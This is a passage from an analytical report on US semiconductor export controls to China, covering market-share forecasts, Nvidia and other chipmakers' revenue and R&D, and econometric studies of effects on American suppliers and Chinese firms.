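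The South Korean figure looks too high. In ITIF's numbers, US firms have the same share of Chinese purchases, about half, in every product category. That would mean US firms sell China $20 billion of memory chips a year, although ITIF puts their share of the world memory market at 25%. Using US firms' world share for each product instead cuts the memory loss to about $10 billion and raises the logic loss to about $34 billion. The total changes little, at about $73 billion, but much more of it comes from processors.

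ITIF's method works poorly for AI accelerators. It assumes that Washington would not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Washington does use that rule for advanced AI chips, so a South Korean or European company could not simply take over Nvidia's orders. Chinese firms might therefore gain far more than 14% of the lost sales, or none of them, depending on their spare capacity.

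The assumption is more plausible for mature chips. If American companies stopped selling analogue chips to China, European and Japanese firms that make similar products could take many of the orders. ITIF projects that those firms would gain $5.8 billion of the $9.7 billion that US firms would lose in analogue chips, and that Chinese firms would gain $1.5 billion. A ban on these older products would hurt US exporters and mostly benefit firms in allied countries, at least until Chinese producers expanded.

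ITIF also projects that five years of full decoupling would reduce the US share of world sales from 48% to 38% and raise the Chinese share only from 6.3% to 7.5%. American firms would by then be spending $15.3 billion a year less on research than they otherwise would. The shares in the smaller scenarios imply that even without decoupling, US firms would supply only about 31% of Chinese demand after five years, down from 50.7% in 2024, though ITIF does not emphasise this. In its baseline, therefore, Chinese buyers turn to other suppliers while American products remain on sale.

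In the same baseline, US chip revenue grows by $78 billion over five years, from $318 billion to $396 billion. Nvidia's revenue alone grew by more than that in a single year. Its revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the projection clearly did not allow for so much growth in AI spending. A loss of $77 billion would severely damage an industry growing at 4.5% a year, but the market that developed could absorb it much more easily.

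### A forecast from 2020

The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, made a similar forecast in March 2020. It expected US chip companies to lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16% of their revenue within three to five years if Washington kept the restrictions then in force, chiefly those on Huawei, and added none. It expected a complete ban on sales to Chinese customers to reduce their share by 18 points and their revenue by 37%. Since US companies started with 48% of the market, they would have been left with about 40% under the existing restrictions and about 30% under a ban.

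The projected losses went beyond immediate sales. Chinese customers would replace American parts, US firms would lose economies of scale and cut research, and their weaker products would then lose customers in other countries too. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls this worst case a "death spiral", in which lower revenue and lower investment keep reinforcing each other.

Washington later imposed much tighter controls than those of 2020, yet US firms had 50.4% of the world chip market in 2024. Their sales in China did shrink as a share of the world market. In 2022, according to CSIS, China accounted for 31.4% of chip purchases and US firms had 53.4% of that market, so their sales in China made up 16.8% of chip sales worldwide. By ITIF's figures, that share was 12.2% in 2024. The two organisations may count differently, but the drop is large, and US firms made up for it by selling more elsewhere.

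The forecast was therefore badly wrong about market share, mostly because of an AI boom that the consultants could hardly have foreseen. The boom brought American chip designers many more orders from American data centres. Without it, the restrictions might have done some of the damage the consultants expected. Anyone planning policy on these projections has to guess demand several years ahead, and that guess affects the result more than the details of the controls do.

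### Nvidia's revenue and research

Nvidia has been the main seller of permitted older and weakened accelerators to China, so its accounts are the most relevant to the argument that such sales fund research. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 roughly matches calendar 2025. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China revenue, by billing address | China revenue, by customer headquarters | R&D | R&D intensity |
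|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | – | 5.3 | 19.6% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | – | 7.3 | 27.2% |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 8.7 | 14.2% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 12.9 | 9.9% |
| 2026 | 215.9 | – | 19.7 | 18.5 | 8.6% |
| First half of 2027 | 177.8 | – | 12.4 | 13.4 | 7.5% |

China has two columns because Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to countries. It used to go by billing location, and the last figures on that basis appear in Stock Analysis' *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)*. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. The second method shows nearly $8 billion more revenue from China for fiscal 2025, probably because Chinese companies placed many orders through offices in places such as Singapore.

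China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2022. The $7.1 billion of sales there exceeded the company's research budget, and its operating profit was about $10 billion. A sudden ban on all sales to China would have forced managers to accept lower profits or cut projects, much as supporters of such sales fear.

Four years later, the choice had largely disappeared. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) spent $7.1 billion on research and still had an operating profit of $63.7 billion. In the first half of that fiscal year, it spent $39.8 billion on share buybacks and $6.3 billion on dividends, together more than three times its research spending. Nvidia also borrowed about $25 billion, but with buybacks on this scale, it was hardly short of money to pay engineers.

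Nvidia's research spending grew fastest relative to revenue when revenue was flat. Between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, total sales stayed at about $27 billion and Chinese sales fell by $1.3 billion, but the company increased research spending by 39%, evidently with future sales in mind. By fiscal 2026, revenue had risen eightfold and research spending by a factor of two and a half.

Expected Chinese sales may still encourage research more than current ones do. Nvidia's forecasts give some evidence about this. In February 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from China for data-centre computing in its outlook for the next quarter, and it repeated the assumption in November. Yet its research spending in the July quarter was 64% higher than a year earlier. The company may still hope to return to China, but it increased research spending without including those sales in its forecasts.

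In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year before, and operating expenses of $9.2 billion. If research took the same share of those expenses as in the previous quarter, it came to about $7.7 billion. The $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold in China before it stopped shipping them would equal about 2% of that quarter's revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that the company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, without data-centre computing revenue from China. Adjusted for that quarter's extra week, the forecast implies growth of about 4% from the October quarter.

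### The revenue that controls on older chips do not reach

Nvidia still does more business with Chinese customers than the H200 figures suggest. Companies with headquarters in China or Hong Kong bought $7.9 billion of its products in the July 2026 quarter. Shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China, which include the H200, came to less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, so at least $7 billion must have come from something other than Hopper shipments to China.

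Some of that will be graphics cards for games and other products that face no comparable controls. Some may be equipment for data centres outside China, since Nvidia classifies sales by the location of the buyer's headquarters, not the place of delivery. A Chinese server maker might also buy chips and build them into machines for customers in other countries.

The data-centre rule of November 2026 threatens part of this revenue because it covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. It also affects purchases that the China figure excludes, such as those of a Malaysian data-centre operator with Chinese tenants. Nvidia's exposure to the rule could therefore be larger or smaller than $7 billion a quarter. Losing these sales would differ from losing the H200 business because they include current products as well as older ones.

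### What the H20 ban cost

The best evidence on the loss of a single older product comes from the H20 licence requirement of April 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. It had sold $4.6 billion of the chips earlier that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

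At $8 billion a quarter, Nvidia's loss would be $32 billion a year, well above the $19.2 billion loss for the entire US industry in ITIF's 25% scenario. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia's highest revenue target for executive pay in fiscal 2026 automatically fell by a similar amount after the controls, from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia's actual revenue was $215.9 billion, about $26 billion above the original target.

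The charge was larger than the $4.0 billion Nvidia spent on research that quarter. Nvidia still raised research spending to $4.3 billion in the following quarter and bought back $9.7 billion of shares, though a poorer company might have frozen hiring. Over the full fiscal year, its research spending rose 43%. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, the licences it later received for the H20 brought in only about $60 million, so renewed Chinese sales do not explain the increase in research spending.

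At the industry's average R&D intensity, $32 billion a year in lost sales would correspond to $5.7 billion in research spending. The figure is $2.8 billion at Nvidia's R&D intensity of 8.6%, and $2.1 billion at the fiscal 2026 rate of 6.5 cents of additional research spending per extra dollar of revenue. All three calculations assume that the sales would have changed the research budget, which the share buybacks make doubtful.

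The same sales under the H200 rules would yield about $8 billion for the US government if the 25% tariff applied to their full value, which is more than any of the three research figures. Nvidia has told investors that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so the tariff reduces the margin that was supposed to fund research. If the main purpose were to support American research, the government could pay for more of it from the tariff than Nvidia would be likely to add on its own.

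Sales of a chip made only for China also carry a risk that revenue figures don't show, so an older product that American customers still buy is safer for the exporter than a weakened new one. Nobody else wanted the H20 in similar volume, and a change in policy left Nvidia with billions of dollars of nearly useless stock. The H200 had been sold worldwide. When Beijing restricted imports of it, Nvidia took a charge of $0.4 billion, less than a tenth of the H20 charge, though it had probably also prepared for smaller volumes by then.

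Nvidia may have lost less than $32 billion a year. In August 2026 it reported supply constraints on its newer systems, and its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter. When older chips need the same scarce memory or factory time as newer ones, filling Chinese orders partly displaces other sales.

### Companies with less room to spare

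The same licence requirement stopped sales of the MI308, the chip AMD had designed for China. AMD's accelerator business was much smaller than Nvidia's at the time. The company took a charge of about $800 million and told investors that the controls would cost it about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025. In 2024 it had revenue of $25.8 billion, 24% of it from China, and spent $6.5 billion on research. The charge pushed AMD into a small operating loss in the second quarter of 2025.

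AMD raised research spending by about a quarter over the year, to roughly $8 billion, despite losing $1.5 billion of sales. It was trying to catch up with Nvidia in the fastest-growing part of the chip market, and cutting research then would have meant giving up. The lost sales may still have delayed some projects, but AMD's accounts can't show how fast research spending would have grown without the loss.

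Companies in China accounted for nearly half of Qualcomm's revenue in fiscal 2024. From late 2020, a US government licence allowed Qualcomm to supply Huawei with chips for 4G phones but not for the newer 5G network. Huawei bought these chips until it could use its own 5G processor, made by SMIC, which it launched in a phone in August 2023. CSIS reported that Qualcomm might lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 as a result.

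Qualcomm's total revenue rose by 9% that year, to $39.0 billion, and its research spending rose slightly, to $8.9 billion. Other customers, including Huawei's Chinese rivals, evidently made up for any revenue it lost. The licence gave Qualcomm some more years of sales and did not prevent Huawei from developing a replacement. But Huawei was on the Entity List and could not be sure the licence would last, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a customer with secure access would have done.

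Micron's case is different because Beijing imposed the restriction. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. CSIS suggests that the ban probably contributed to the 49% fall in Micron's revenue in fiscal 2023. The ban can explain only a small part of that fall, because the fiscal year ended in August and memory prices had been collapsing for months before the ban. Micron has since decided to stop supplying server chips to China, and ITIF treats the episode as a warning that Beijing can cause decoupling even if Washington does not.

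### Thirty companies compared

Individual accounts cannot show what a company would have done without the controls. To get closer to an answer, CSIS compared companies affected by the controls with companies that were not. It took the 30 firms in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip companies, as of September 2024 and sorted them by what their managers had said about the controls on calls with investors.

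For each group, CSIS compared total research spending in the two years before a control with the total for the two years after. It weighted every firm equally, so the largest budgets did not dominate the average.

| Control | Increase in research, affected firms | Increase in research, other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity Listing, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Chip and tool controls, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

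This is a simple form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Hardly anyone believes that the controls raised research spending by 41 percentage points, as the result for 2022 would imply if read literally. CSIS itself points out that the affected firms sold advanced processors, memory and tools for AI data centres, so the controls fell on the companies that gained most from the AI boom.

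The affected firms raised research by 68%, but the effect of the controls depends on how much AI demand alone would have raised it. If demand alone would have raised research by 80%, for example, the controls reduced the increase by 12 points. If it would have raised research by 55%, the controls would appear to have added 13 points. Comparison with the unaffected firms cannot establish how much demand alone would have added, because few of them had the same surge in orders.

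Nvidia spent 71% more on research in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined than in the previous two years, almost the average for the affected group. The way CSIS chose its companies may have added to the problem, because an index drawn up two years after the controls favours firms that had done well by then and leaves out any that had shrunk too far to qualify.

CSIS offers three other explanations. Governments were subsidising the industry through the CHIPS Act and similar programmes elsewhere. Chip companies kept their most demanding customers, such as American cloud providers and TSMC, and continued to learn from them. The leading firms had large market shares and high profits, so they could absorb a loss without cutting research. Nvidia's accounts fit the last explanation well.

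The comparison for 2019 is easier to interpret because the AI boom had not begun and the pandemic's surge in demand for electronics helped both groups. Research spending rose at about the same rate in each, while patent filings rose by 21% at affected firms and 12% at the others. CSIS found no manager who blamed the listing for a decline in innovation. The Huawei listing is relevant to a ban on older technology because it applied to old products as well as new ones unless the supplier obtained a licence. But it concerned one customer, and licences allowed some suppliers to keep selling to it, so the result does not show how these firms would have coped with losing the whole Chinese market.

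## Statistical studies of exporting firms and trade

Economists estimate what exporters would have done without the controls from the behavior of firms or products that the controls did not cover. They mainly use difference-in-differences and event studies, for both American exporters and Chinese firms.

### How the methods work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier's research budget rises from 100 to 104 after Washington puts one of its Chinese customers on the Entity List. A similar firm without such a customer raises its budget from 100 to 112 over the same years. The difference-in-differences estimate of the listing's effect is:

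(104 − 100) − (112 − 100) = −8

The affected supplier spends more than before, but 8 less than if it had kept pace with the other firm. A company's research budget can therefore rise every year even if the controls keep it lower than it would otherwise be.

The estimate is reliable only if both groups of firms would have grown at the same pace without the export control, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups grew at similar rates in earlier years. That check cannot detect a shock that arrives at the same time as the control and helps only one group, as the AI boom did in the CSIS comparison of 30 firms.

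Studies typically involve hundreds of firms and many listing dates. Some researchers use matching, which pairs each affected firm with an unaffected one that looked similar before the listing. They also need to exclude firms affected by an earlier listing from the comparison group for later ones, because those firms may still be losing sales.

An event study uses share prices over a few weeks. Researchers estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market and use this to predict their return around an announcement. The actual return minus the predicted return is called the abnormal return. If the shares were predicted to gain 1% but lost 1.5%, the abnormal return is −2.5%. Little else is likely to affect the same group of companies in the same few days, so the cause is fairly clear. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Economists also use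 the term "event study" for a difference-in-differences estimate made separately for each month or year around a change.

### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies with Chinese customers that the US government had put on the Entity List, a list of companies with military ties, or a list of buyers that officials could not verify. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study in 2024 and a revision in February 2025, and the *Journal of Financial Economics* published it in 2026. The estimates below come from the February 2025 revision.

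The researchers collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations by hand from the three lists and searched for them in FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier relationships drawn from company filings, investor presentations and press releases. They found American suppliers for 92 of them. The share-price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 events between 2010 and 2022. Events outnumber suppliers because some suppliers had several customers on the lists, and Washington sometimes added a customer's subsidiaries later.

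In the 20 trading days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell an average of 2.5% more than the market model predicted. Most of the fall came in the first few days. Results varied widely, and in more than a quarter of the events the shares did better than predicted.

The average supplier lost $857 million of market value. Across 156 suppliers, that comes to about $134 billion, which the study rounds to $130 billion. A few very large companies strongly influence these figures, since the affected suppliers had average assets of $15 billion but median assets of only $1.9 billion. The loss includes investors' guesses about sales many years ahead and their fear of further controls, so it is not money that the companies could have spent on engineers. In a later paper on mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that managers of funds holding these shares responded by selling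 shares of exporters to China, so the managers were probably worried about more than one lost customer.

To measure the effects on the business itself, the researchers compared affected suppliers with similarly sized American firms in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

| Outcome | Estimated effect on affected suppliers |
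|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit, relative to assets | Fell by a quarter of the affected firms' average |
| Cash flow, relative to assets | Fell by a fifth of the affected firms' average |
| Capital spending, relative to assets | No significant change |
| Total number of customers | About −13% |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The revenue estimate is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 14%. The researchers also left out 17 cases in which a supplier's shares had reacted more strongly to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. This exclusion may make the losses look somewhat larger, though they report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

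Suppliers withdrew from China further than the law required. Even when a Chinese customer was not on any list, they ended the relationship 50% to 75% more often than the comparison firms did. They also found fewer new Chinese customers. The paper reports a decline of 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%. Suppliers may have feared that other Chinese buyers would pass the goods on, which could make the American exporter liable, or that the US government would list those buyers next.

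The suppliers also did not replace the lost customers within three years, either at home or in Europe and allied Asian countries. ITIF's projections include only the sales that a control directly prevents, so they may miss some of this wider loss. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) similarly found that after Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014, the affected American firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

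Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. Capital spending is a poor substitute because it covers buildings and machines, while companies record most research as an expense. A chip designer without factories can spend billions on research and little on capital. The fall in employment might include engineers, or only sales and production staff. The fall in profit also doesn't show whether companies cut research, since a company that keeps its engineers after losing sales will report a larger drop than one that dismisses them.

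The study found that banks cut their term loans to affected suppliers by nearly half relative to the comparison firms, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods. Credit lines did not change significantly. A company that relied on bank loans would have lost sales and credit at about the same time, so research cuts are most likely at such companies.

### When other countries keep selling

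Washington can also restrict a product for every Chinese buyer. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines four waves of such controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023 (when the October 2023 revision took effect). It uses monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States and six other exporters: the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

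The method adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. The researchers asked whether exports of controlled products to China changed more than exports of the same products to other countries, and also more than exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. Neither a worldwide slump in memory chips nor a general slowdown in China would therefore count as an effect of the controls. A coefficient b in the model corresponds to a percentage change of 100 × (eᵇ − 1). For chipmaking equipment from the six other exporters, b is 0.508, an increase of 66.2%.

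| Exporter | Controlled chips sold to China | Controlled equipment sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −21.6% | No significant change |
| Six other exporters together | No significant change | +66.2% |
| European Union | No significant change | +139% |
| Japan | −16% | +65% |
| Singapore | +37% | +94% |
| Taiwan | −26% | −38% |

The American and Japanese chip results are only weakly significant. A second estimate for the United States, limited to months with some trade, shows a 36% fall in chip exports. American exporters mostly sold less rather than leaving the market. The method uses these companies' sales in other countries as part of its baseline, so the true loss could be larger than either figure if those sales also fell, as Basker and Kamal found after the Russian restrictions.

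American equipment exports to China did not fall significantly, so the extra European and Japanese equipment did not simply replace lost American orders. China was buying far more equipment overall, and its equipment imports in December 2023 were nearly twice as high as a year earlier. American toolmakers kept roughly the same sales but lost market share, missing most of the growth.

Some of that boom probably had little to do with American controls. China was building new factories under long-standing government plans, and those factories needed machines. To allow for this, Bonnet and colleagues controlled for Chinese demand for broader groups of products, which lowered the estimated increase from 66% to about 37%. Chinese companies were also stockpiling. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls during 2023, and buyers had good reason to order before those rules tightened.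 The estimated increase was 28% for the October 2022 wave and 74% for the November 2023 wave. If many of these purchases were early orders, later sales should have fallen, but the data end too soon to tell.

Even by the lower estimate, when a country restricts equipment exports on its own, its companies give up growth while the buyer gets similar machines elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues found the same pattern among suppliers to Chinese companies on the US lists. Revenue rose by about 14% to 17% at suppliers based in allied countries, though their profits did not rise significantly.

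Drawing on such results, Macchiavelli, one of the study's co-authors, calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" if Washington wants to keep its leverage over China, in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that a firm's position relative to its competitors matters more than its lost sales. They see a greater danger in foreign companies undercutting the controls and helping China develop substitutes, and argue that the United States should work with its allies to close off those routes.

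The trade data support the argument about coordination, at least for chips. The other exporters did not, on average, sell China more of the controlled chips, and Taiwan sold fewer. The Foreign Direct Product Rule applies to many of these chips, and Taiwanese manufacturers work closely with American designers. The same six exporters' sales of controlled chips to Russia fell more sharply, by about 93%, although most of that drop probably reflects the much broader sanctions that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

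A US ban on older chipmaking tools would do little to limit Chinese factories as long as Dutch and Japanese companies sold comparable machines. But other foreign companies cannot easily replace Nvidia as a supplier of older AI accelerators, so a Chinese customer who loses access to the H200 has to buy a Chinese chip, smuggle a foreign one or manage with less computing power.

### Did American suppliers innovate less?

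In *Export controls and innovation performance*, Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined matching with difference-in-differences and found that adding Chinese firms to the Entity List reduced innovation among their American suppliers. A conference poster, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, reports a similar decline in suppliers' innovation output and an abnormal fall of 2.93% in their share prices, close to the New York Fed estimate.

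Lost revenue may not be the only reason a firm's patenting falls after a listing. Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, that sanctions in a technology field reduced patenting by American firms with Chinese research collaborators. Selling older chips to China would not restore those collaborations, so that fall does not by itself show how much research the lost sales had funded.

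These results can be consistent with the rising research budgets at Nvidia, AMD and other large companies, because a statistical study that counts each supplier equally estimates the effect on a typical firm, while a few large firms account for much of the industry's research. Suppose that 95 small suppliers each cut a $50 million research budget by 10%, while five large ones each raise a $5 billion budget by 10%. The average change per firm is a 9% cut, but total research spending rises by about 7%.

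The CSIS comparison for Huawei's 2019 listing conflicts more directly with Anwar and colleagues' result, because patent filings grew faster at the affected firms than at the others. CSIS covered only large companies and did not match them with similar ones, so their result is probably the better guide to a typical supplier. The accounts deserve more weight for the companies that do most of the research, and they show little sign of cuts.

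If so, the argument that Chinese sales fund research applies better to smaller suppliers than to Nvidia. Licences for the H200 would do little for those suppliers. A maker of radio components or test equipment that lost its largest Chinese customer would gain more from permission to sell its own older products.

### How much applies to older products

None of these studies separates sales of older technology from sales of newer technology. The New York Fed study uses the listing of a customer as its event, but listings vary widely in what they restrict. SMIC's listing left more room for sales of older tools than Huawei's did, because Washington would normally refuse licences only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The study treats both listings as the same kind of event, so the 8.6% loss of revenue is an average across bans of very different breadth. The company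 accounts it uses also end in 2022, before the restrictions on accelerators had much time to affect sales.

The customs codes in the trade study are even broader. A single code covers processors and controllers, from the chip in a washing machine to an AI accelerator. If banned chips made up a fifth of the exports under a code and those exports stopped, the total would fall by 20% even if sales of older chips stayed the same. New sales of weakened chips such as the A800 could also hide part of the loss.

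Bonnet and colleagues convert their results into an equivalent export tax:

tax rate = −(proportional change in exports) ÷ ε

Here ε measures how strongly trade responds to costs. With their central value of 5, the 21.6% fall in American chip exports is equivalent to a 4.3% tax. A complete ban on a particular chip is far harsher than that. The figure is probably low because the same codes also cover many uncontrolled products.

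Customs figures also record where goods are shipped from, not which company earns the money. An Nvidia accelerator shipped straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese customer counts as a Taiwanese export, and a machine that an American company builds in Singapore counts as a Singaporean one. The fall in American chip exports is therefore a poor measure of what American chip designers lost.

China has never received an EUV lithography machine, so any increase in its lithography imports must have come from older DUV technology. But customs codes do not separate the most capable DUV machines from much older ones, a difference that matters a great deal for a factory trying to make 7-nanometre chips.

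The H20 ban of April 2025 is closer to a direct test, because it stopped sales of one product on a known date. But a difference-in-differences study also needs a similar company that was not subject to the ban, and AMD, the obvious comparison for Nvidia, faced the same licence requirement.

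## Statistical studies of Chinese firms

Economists have found signs that Chinese companies spend more on research after losing an American supplier, but also signs that they make fewer and worse products. The evidence comes mainly from a 2007 US rule and from the rapid growth of the Entity List since 2018.

### The 2007 rule and its comparison group

In June 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued what became known as the China Military Catch-All Rule. It required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The goods, which included computers, telephone switching equipment, machine tools, lasers and jet engines, had not needed a licence for China before, so they were less sensitive than products already controlled. In that respect the rule resembles a ban on older technology more than a ban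 on the latest chips. Civilian buyers could still import the goods, but exporters struggled to work out which Chinese companies had military ties, and many avoided any sale that might break the law.

A July 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 of the product codes used in customs records. After public comments and a review, officials dropped 18 codes and kept 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported only products from the 18. Both groups had bought specialised goods that American officials had wanted to control, so they should resemble each other more than either resembles the average Chinese manufacturer. The study applies difference-in-differences to about 10,400 firms between 2000 and 2013.

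Officials chose the 18 codes by considering a product's military usefulness first, then how much of it American firms exported, and then whether other countries sold it. The dropped codes include textile machinery, laboratory reagents and many measuring instruments, but no computers and almost no telecoms equipment. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) note in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that Chinese makers of computers and telecoms equipment did especially well in patenting between 2007 and 2011. If those industries bought more of the controlled goods, the affected firms' patents might have grown faster even without the rule.

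### More research, from a low base

The table gives the estimated effects on firms that had imported controlled goods.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
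| Other applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Other countries' products did not make up for the lost American ones. The share of affected firms doing research rose within two years and stayed higher, and their patenting stayed higher for at least six years. These firms also applied for more patents in fields unrelated to the missing goods, so they were doing more than copying what they could no longer buy.

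The percentages are less exact than they look. Total applications appear to rise by less than either of the two categories that make them up, which could not happen with ordinary averages. The cause is the scale that the researchers used:

asinh(y) = log(y + √(y² + 1))

This function behaves much like a logarithm but also works when y is zero, which matters because most firms applied for no patents in a typical year. When a sample contains many zeros, the percentages the function produces depend partly on the units of measurement. For example, measuring spending in yuan rather than thousands of yuan can change the result.

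Measuring the share of firms that reported any research spending or applied for any patent avoids this problem. Before 2007, about 32% of the firms reported research spending in a given year, and the rule raised that share by 3.6 percentage points. About 12% applied for a patent, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 points. The 41.3% rise in applications amounts to roughly one extra application a year for every ten firms.

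### Suppliers of substitutes

The importers in the study were customers for the restricted goods, as Alibaba is for Nvidia's accelerators. In 2007, the closest equivalent to Huawei was a Chinese firm that made the kind of goods the rule restricted.

Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 such manufacturers that supplied affected importers with 677 suppliers of the products that officials had dropped from the rule. Applications for patents related to the controlled products rose by 361%, from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. The suppliers' R&D spending and total patent applications did not change significantly, so they may have redirected existing research towards the restricted products without doing much more research overall.

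The tax invoices that link suppliers to customers start only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that tried to develop a substitute in those years would appear in the data as a supplier only if it succeeded and won an importer's business, which could exaggerate the increase. But the share of suppliers with a related patent application began to rise in 2007, the year of the rule, which is consistent with a response to it.

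### How well the findings hold up

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis after matching each affected importer with a firm of similar size, growth, productivity and research history. They also allowed for different trends in different industries, which addresses part of the concern about computers and telecoms. Patent applications still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D spending shrank to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant. Because 83% of the firms in the matched sample already did research before 2007, the test provides little evidence about firms that had done none.

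Another check, synthetic difference-in-differences, gives more weight to comparison firms whose earlier trends were similar to those of the affected firms. It needs complete data for every year, which cut the sample by about two-thirds. With this method, the increase in R&D spending remained significant, but the increase in total patents did not. The result for patents related to the controlled products held up best across the two checks. These patents are also the most relevant to whether a ban encourages substitutes.

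The affected firms also filed more invention patent applications that examiners later granted, which suggests that the extra applications were not all copies of foreign inventions. Since 2008, Chinese patent law has treated technology known anywhere in the world as prior art, so examiners should reject copies. Controls for market concentration, trade and tariffs made little difference to the main results, but the researchers did not control for government subsidies.

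Nearly all the measurable response came from firms that the state did not own. State-owned companies contributed only 972 of some 71,000 yearly observations, too few to show whether they responded strongly or not at all. In studies of the Entity List, however, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found a stronger research response at state-owned companies, and *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that state-owned enterprises led the increase in innovation among listed firms' Chinese suppliers and competitors. The suppliers' shares rose 3.48% more than expected after the listings, so investors thought the suppliers would gain business.

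### When China was the exporter

Foreign companies responded in a similar way when China restricted its own exports. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in products such as magnets and electronics. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) summarises a study by Alfaro and co-authors, which found a worldwide surge in innovation and exports in industries outside China that used rare earths heavily. The cuts also encouraged alternative supplies, according to Liu and colleagues' account of the same study.

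The rare-earth case makes it less likely that the response to the 2007 rule came only from Chinese industrial policy. But it is an imperfect guide to chips, because manufacturers in Japan, Europe and the United States could buy whatever equipment they needed to use less of the rare earths or process them elsewhere, whereas Chinese chipmakers face restrictions on both the product and the tools for replacing it. Older chips do resemble rare earths in that the product stays the same. A Chinese engineer trying to match the H200 has a fixed target, while Nvidia's best chip improves every year or two.

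### Companies on the Entity List shrink

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, measured what happened to the finances of Chinese firms after Washington put them on the Entity List. Of 1,227 Chinese names on the list, they found 149 companies with enough data in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts. They compared these with similar unlisted firms between 2012 and 2024.

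| Outcome | Average estimated effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Cash assets | −51% |
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Profit before tax | No significant change |
| Solvency ratio | No significant change |

Revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five. The five-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020, because those listed later did not have enough years of data.

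Export controls restrict what a company can buy, and this could make its sales collapse for several reasons. The company may be unable to fill its orders, its products may be worse without American parts, or customers may avoid it because they consider it risky. Cao and colleagues describe how Huawei and its chip designer HiSilicon lost market share after the listing cut them off from the newest chips made by TSMC and Samsung. Selling Huawei older parts might have saved some of those sales, but it would not have reassured customers worried about dealing with a listed company.

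The result for solvency is weaker than it appears. Albertson and colleagues included only listed firms with at least three years of accounts after the listing. This excluded any company that went bankrupt in the first year, which would make the controls look less harmful than they were. Other companies may have stopped supplying accounts because they no longer wanted foreign credit, and the database does not distinguish them from failed ones. If many of the companies that stopped supplying accounts were doing well with Chinese finance, the study would overstate the damage.

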